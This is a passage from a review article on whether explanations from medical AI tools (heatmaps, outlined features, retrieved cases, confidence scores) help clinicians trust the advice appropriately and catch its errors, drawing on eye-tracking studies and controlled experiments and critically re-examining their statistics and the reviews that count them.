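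After the experiment, physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but rated the past cases at only 1.4. Yet the past cases had the highest gaze ratio of the four explanations, at 6.1, while the ranking of patient data had the lowest, at 3.3. This is probably because the past cases took more reading, whereas the ranking was a chart that physicians could take in quickly.

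The number of fixations did not correlate with the usefulness rating for any of the four explanations. Nagendran and colleagues take this as a sign that self-reports miss important parts of how people use explanations. That may be true, but with only 19 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.46 would not have been statistically significant. Gaze was also not strongly related to how far physicians moved towards the AI's dose.

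### Dermatologists looked more when they disagreed

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature Communications* in May 2025. About 50 dermatologists took part online while software tracked their gaze through a webcam, and another 25 wore eye-tracking glasses. Each diagnosed 16 images, half melanomas and half moles, with the AI's diagnosis but no explanation. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with an added explanation that named a feature of the lesion and outlined where it appeared.

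Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent (p = 0.013). It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. The dermatologists always used the explained AI last, as in Chanda and colleagues' earlier three-phase study, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

In the group with glasses, accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points with the explanation, or about nine of 400 diagnoses, which was not significant. This group agreed with the AI 355 times with the explanation and 342 times without it. These figures imply that they agreed with about 11 more correct diagnoses and two more wrong ones. The small gain therefore came from agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right, not from catching more of its mistakes.

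Dermatologists looked around more when they disagreed with the AI. The table shows the average number of fixations per image:

| | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made over a third more fixations when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, in both phases. With the explanation, they made 18 percent more fixations when they agreed and 16 percent more when they disagreed, so there is no sign that they consulted it specifically to resolve disagreements. Some increase was likely anyway, because the explanation put more on the screen. For images the AI got wrong, fixations did not differ significantly between the two phases.

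These counts cover the whole case and don't separate looks at the explanation from looks at the lesion, so the study can't show how much dermatologists attended to the explanation, although that was one of its aims.

The researchers measured how difficult each image was by how much the dermatologists disagreed about it. If a share p called the lesion a melanoma, the difficulty is the entropy of their answers:

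difficulty = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This measure of disagreement is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.72 if they split 80 to 20, and 1 if they split evenly. Harder images attracted slightly more fixations when dermatologists saw the diagnosis alone (a correlation of 0.14). With the explanation, the correlation was 0.13 in both the webcam group and the group with glasses, but 0.01 when the groups were combined. The glasses recorded more than twice as many fixations as the webcams, so combining the groups probably hid the weak relation present in both. The lower combined correlation is therefore probably not a sign that explanations made hard cases easier to read.

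Experience made a bigger difference. Among dermatologists wearing glasses, those with more years of experience made far fewer fixations. The correlation between experience and fixations was −0.78 when they saw only the diagnosis and −0.61 when they also saw the explanation. An expert's brief look may therefore reflect skill rather than trust in the AI.

### Explanations that send readers back to the X-ray

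An explanation might be more useful for checking advice if it directed clinicians to the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues tested this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking in AI-Assisted Chest* (2026). They asked 56 medical students and doctors to judge whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card, without a heatmap, describing where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The other half saw the advice without a card.

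When the advice was wrong, participants with the card switched their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 without it, and looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3. Both differences were larger for wrong advice than for correct advice, as one would hope. But the share of time spent on the X-ray stayed about the same, so participants with the card took longer over the whole case without concentrating more on the image.

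The extra looking did not clearly lead to better decisions. Participants rejected 56.5 percent of the wrong advice with the card and 51.2 percent without it. This difference of about nine decisions out of 168 in each group could easily be due to chance, and Han and colleagues do not claim that diagnosis improved. They also caution that more switching may reflect uncertainty or a more demanding screen instead of careful checking.

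A marked region can draw attention to a lesion and also prompt a wider search. In the pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes presented as AI output, and again without boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner, but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and looked over more of the lungs. The session with boxes always came first, so some of the extra time may have come from not having seen the images before.

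One of the three radiologists accepted eight of the 12 false boxes on X-rays without a lesion, while the others accepted one each. On the X-rays with correct boxes, this radiologist typically took about 5 seconds, compared with 13 to 15 for the others, and looked over much less of the lungs. At least part of the problem was a habit of reading fast, rather than too much trust in the boxes, because without boxes the same radiologist took only about 4 seconds and got five of the 12 X-rays without a lesion wrong.

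### Whether gaze can measure trust

The sepsis physicians looked at the screen more when the AI's advice was unsafe, and most of them rejected that advice. Long looks at an AI's advice can therefore be a sign of doubt rather than trust, but they can equally come from interest, confusion or a long text.

Research outside medicine hasn't found a consistent relationship between trust and where people look. Drivers who trust an automated car often check on it less. But in *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, a simulator study of 34 people, drivers with more trust looked at the displays inside the car more often and for longer. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment on spatial reasoning in which people who looked more at the AI's recommendation relied on it more, although their gaze was unrelated to the trust they reported.

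A clear shift in gaze can support opposite conclusions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people reviewing nurses' shift plans gave the plan a median of 71.2 percent of their fixations when the AI's advice had no explanation, and 63.5 percent when it had one. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan. If the advice were wrong, the same shift could mean that people had stopped checking when they should have continued.

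Gaze is better suited to measuring whether people check advice than whether they trust it. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it this way in a drone-monitoring task, because results alone may not show whether people verified the AI's messages. For clinical explanations, the most useful analysis would compare clinicians who looked at an explanation with those who did not, separately for correct and wrong advice. If looking helped, those who looked would reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice. Researchers would still need to randomize who saw the explanation, because clinicians who already doubt the advice may be more likely to look.

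Researchers could also ask clinicians to think aloud to find out why they looked at an explanation. The dermatology researchers suggest combining this with eye tracking, though Nagendran and colleagues warn that talking through a task can change how people do it.

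## What the studies agree on and where they differ

The table groups the main experiments by what participants saw. Where possible, the last three columns give the effect of adding an explanation to the AI's answer. "No clear change" means any difference could easily be due to chance, and a dash means the study has no usable comparison.

| Study | Explanation | Participants | Wrong advice? | Trust | Accuracy | Response to wrong advice |
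|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Wang; Carvallo and colleagues; Abbaspour Onari and colleagues | Attention-based displays | 32 clinicians; 5 medical experts; 7 radiologists | Not analysed | Poor ratings | – | – |
| Jabbour and colleagues (2023) | Grad-CAM | 457 hospital clinicians | Yes | – | No clear change | No clear change |
| Kayser and colleagues | Grad-CAM, text or both | 85 doctors and students | Yes | Lower with heatmaps than with text | No clear change | Text did 6.2 points worse than heatmaps |
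| Prinster's team | Boxes or comparison images made by radiologists | 220 physicians | Yes | Faster agreement with boxes | Boxes did 7.5 points better with correct advice | No clear difference |
| Chanda and colleagues (2024) | Outlines with named features | 116 dermatology clinicians | Yes | Up a quarter of a point out of 10 | No clear change | No clear change |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | Outlines with named features | 76 dermatologists | Yes | – | Up 2.8 points | – |
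| Xu and colleagues | Grad-CAM, similar images or text | 153 primary care physicians | Yes | – | No clear change | Too few correct first answers to tell |
| Jin and colleagues | SmoothGrad heatmaps | 35 neurosurgeons | 3 of 25 scans | – | No clear change | Too few cases to tell |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Matching training images with heatmaps | 10 ultrasound clinicians | Yes | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change in appropriate reliance |
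| Rezaeian and colleagues | Tumour outlines | 28 clinicians | Probably | No clear change | Down about 7 points | – |
| Panigutti and colleagues | Marked diagnoses with text | 28 healthcare workers | No | No clear change | Moved closer to correct advice | – |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Four explanations at once | 19 intensive care physicians | Yes | – | – | Looked no more at the explanations |

Two of these studies found that adding an explanation clearly changed overall accuracy, but in opposite directions. All participants in both studies saw the version without explanations first, so practice, fatigue or harder images could account for some or all of either result. No study in the table found that explanations clearly made clinicians better overall at rejecting wrong advice. Four studies compared trust ratings with and without an explanation, and only Chanda's found a rise.

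### What the reviews counted

Reviews are more favourable. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations raised trust in five, had no clear effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two.

All five positive results come from clinicians' own reports. The largest study surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and use AI if they found its results explainable. In another, 70 percent of pathologists agreed that saliency maps had increased their trust. By contrast, an experiment in which 223 physicians read X-rays with or without annotations found little or no effect on trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies, and noted that none had tried to establish how much trust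 would be appropriate.

The 2026 imaging review by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 studies. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34. These counts weight all studies equally regardless of size, and 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. The review also provides little evidence on attention weights, which account for two of the 101 uses of explanation methods it lists.

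A bigger problem is that a study could count as positive if clinicians with an explained AI did better than clinicians with no AI, even if the AI's answer accounted for the whole benefit. Studies of this kind can't show that the explanation helped, however many of them agree. The 23 successes include the brain tumour study, although most of its gain came with the AI's prediction.

The comparisons that isolate the heatmap's effect are less encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 16 orthopaedists did no better when coloured saliency maps accompanied the AI's predictions. They also discuss a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, but exclude it from their counts because people had designed the explanations. In that experiment, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

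In one study during real emergency care, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, and they did not change their diagnoses. This is weak evidence against heatmaps, because the predictions had no detectable effect either.

### Why trust might rise without accuracy

The findings on trust and accuracy differ partly because researchers measured the two differently. Many reports of higher trust come from surveys that asked clinicians what they thought of an explanation, while the null results for accuracy come from experiments with a comparison condition that showed only the prediction. Chanda's study found both higher trust and a null result for accuracy in the same people, but the rise in trust was small and could reflect the order of the rounds.

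If the gap is real, it may be because a heatmap shows where the model's evidence is but not what it is. The neurosurgeons in Jin's study complained of this. Yet accuracy barely changed when Chanda and colleagues named the feature in each outlined region, and readers accepted more wrong advice when Kayser and colleagues gave reasons in words. These results suggest that giving a reason is not enough if the reader can't check it.

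An experiment outside medicine supports this. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test along with AI answers, 60 percent of which were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5 percent, and those who also saw a language model's explanations scored 72.5 percent. Those with explanations corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5 percent for those without. A reader can follow a written argument and find the faulty step. This is harder with visual puzzles, and there a language model's explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

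Another reason is that plausible explanations also accompany wrong answers. On the chest X-rays that Chapagai and colleagues studied, a clinician who trusted plausible heatmaps would have trusted many wrong answers. But this can't be the only reason, because the heatmaps in Jabbour's 2023 study pointed to irrelevant parts of the body, yet most of the harm from the biased models remained.

Clinicians may also use explanations to confirm what they already think. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 23 clinicians decided whether to admit patients who had cancer and COVID-19. With an explanation, typical decision times were shorter when clinicians agreed with the AI (38 seconds, versus 48 without one) and longer when they disagreed (84 seconds, versus 61). The researchers saw a risk of confirmation bias. However, the explained cases always came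 last, so practice could have made agreement faster, and the slower disagreement could be chance.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews in which some physicians and pharmacists misused explanations to confirm their initial judgement. The dermatologists in Chanda's study also trusted the AI far more when it agreed with them. But that finding is about agreement with the AI's answer and does not explain why adding a heatmap would raise trust further.

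Finally, an explanation may add little when the prediction is already good. This fits the brain tumour study, where physicians were already about as accurate as the AI before they saw a heatmap. It fits the others less well, because Chanda's clinicians and Nicolson's participants were still clearly less accurate than the AI when they saw the explanation.

Participants in Cohen's first experiment had even more room to improve by learning when to follow the AI, but the explanation did not help them do so. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles with an AI that they knew was about 76 percent accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 percent when they saw an explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

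### Chemotherapy prescriptions and sleep recordings

Experiments on two other clinical tasks seem to disagree about whether explanations help. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, studied 41 physicians and pharmacists who used decision support regularly. The participants confirmed or rejected chemotherapy prescriptions in a mock-up of a familiar tool, which Lu describes in *Clinical decision support*. The AI's recommendation was sometimes wrong, and it came either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation:

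- **Local:** why the AI made this recommendation.
- **Global:** how the model works in general.
- **Example-based:** similar cases from the data.
- **Counterfactual:** what would have to differ for the recommendation to change.

Participants found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand, but did not consider the AI more competent when they saw them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, explanations made participants more inclined to accept recommendations without helping them identify the incorrect ones. Clearer explanations therefore did not solve over-reliance. Some participants skipped long explanations, and several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because of the mental effort.

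In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark arousals, or brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. The AI's suggestions came either alone or with confidence scores and displays of the signals that had influenced it. Scorers either saw the suggestions from the start or used them to review their own completed work. They report, as the study's main result, that explanations improved performance by about 30 percent during review.

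That figure is a ratio of ratios. For each condition, the researchers divided the scorers' F1 score by the AI's own:

| Condition | AI alone | Scorers with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, suggestions only | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Review, with explanations | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| From the start, suggestions only | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

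The 30 percent comes from dividing 0.90 by 0.69. The scorers' F1 score was only 13 percent higher. Each condition used a different patient, and the AI did worse on the two patients with explanations, which raises the ratio even if the scorers do no better. When scorers had help from the start, their score was lower with explanations, yet the ratio was higher.

The measured benefit also depends on which annotations are treated as correct. The scores in the table use annotations from the dataset used to train the AI. Kraft and colleagues also scored the review sessions against a consensus of the eight participants and the original annotator. Against that consensus, the scorers' average F1 score across both kinds of review was 0.57 both before and after they saw the AI's suggestions, because they found more real arousals but also added more false ones. They added more events when they saw explanations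 and seldom deleted any, so much of the apparent benefit may be closer agreement with the AI.

The scorers rated the AI's usefulness at 9.0 out of 10 with explanations and 7.4 without them, but scoring took nearly twice as long with explanations. Despite its headline, the sleep study gives little reason to doubt the chemotherapy study's finding that explanations increase acceptance more than they improve judgement.

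### Deciding first, showing confidence and retrieving cases

If explanations don't reliably expose errors, a tool could instead make clinicians think before they accept its advice, for example by asking for their decision before showing the AI's answer. Such designs are called cognitive forcing. Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to deliberate.

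The clinical evidence is mixed on whether clinicians should decide before seeing the AI's output. Fogliato's veterinary radiologists agreed less with the AI when they had to decide first, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues found about the same final accuracy in both orders. In the sleep study, scorers' errors in the total number of arousals, relative to the AI's, were about four times as large when they had the AI from the start as when they used it for review. But the patients differed between conditions, review took about twice as long, and six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start.

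The imaging review also covers a "frictional" and a "judicial" design. The frictional design, tested on 16 clinicians, offered similar cases instead of a coloured overlay, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. The judicial design presented evidence for and against a diagnosis to ten clinicians, whose accuracy and trust calibration improved. Ud Din and colleagues think such designs work because they make clinicians compare alternatives. That is plausible, but both studies were small and had the same lead author, so another group should repeat them.

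Clinicians often ask for the model's confidence. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 22 of 23 wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was. In Chapagai's X-ray study, the model's confidence was also a better guide to errors than heatmaps were. But Rezaeian and colleagues found that showing probabilities barely changed accuracy. Low model confidence made clinicians trust the AI less in their study, but not in Chanda's.

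Evidence from outside medicine is no stronger. Probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy in either of Cohen's comparisons. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, the AI's confidence poorly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent.

A third option is to retrieve labelled cases that clinicians can compare with their patient's. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed 69 US physicians 12 chest X-rays each. In the retrieval condition, the AI's diagnosis appeared alongside four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. The AI was right two-thirds of the time.

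| What physicians saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and retrieved cases | 69% | 27% |

The researchers conclude that retrieval outperformed the other displays, but it beat the diagnosis alone by only 5 points, and each figure has a margin of error of 12 points or more. When the advice was wrong, accuracy hardly varied between displays, which the researchers interpret as physicians relying on their own expertise. But as in Xu's experiment, physicians got few answers right to begin with, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another would not have changed their score.

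Solomon and colleagues also report that retrieval helped most when physicians had little confidence, with about 30 percent accuracy compared with 15 percent for the AI's diagnosis alone. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the display may have affected which cases were counted as low-confidence. Similar images did not clearly help physicians in Xu's study, and those in Prinster's did worse with comparison images than with boxes when the advice was correct. Retrieval is easy to add to a tool, but there is little evidence yet that it helps clinicians catch errors.

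### Expertise, task and explanation quality

Findings differ on who benefits from explanations. In the experiment with 223 physicians that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, annotations significantly improved accuracy among internal and emergency medicine physicians (p = 0.042) but not among radiologists (p = 0.12), though these p-values don't establish that the groups responded differently. Among Chanda's participants, those with more dermoscopy experience benefited slightly more.

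Solomon and colleagues conclude that saliency maps harm experts. When the AI was right, their radiologists scored about 50 percent with a map and 60 percent with the diagnosis alone. With 25 radiologists, the difference is roughly five answers. The radiologists also scored about 20 points lower with maps than the other physicians did, which is surprising for specialists. The survey asked for the "most important clinical finding", so some radiologists may have chosen a different abnormality that was also present.

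The type of task is a more promising explanation for the differences. Marking a region seems to help less when the lesion is already visible, as with brain tumours, than when the reader has to find it and can check the marked spot at once, as in the experiment Hatherley and colleagues cite. The logic questions in Cohen's study fit this pattern, because people could check the explanation against the question.

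Better explanations may also help. Ud Din and colleagues compare studies of prostate MRI. Ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. Seven others rated explanations based on clinical concepts well and scored lesions more accurately. The studies had different designs, so the type of explanation may not account for all of the difference.

Better explanations can also make errors more persuasive, as highly rated text explanations did in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues. Improving every explanation equally would therefore not solve this problem.
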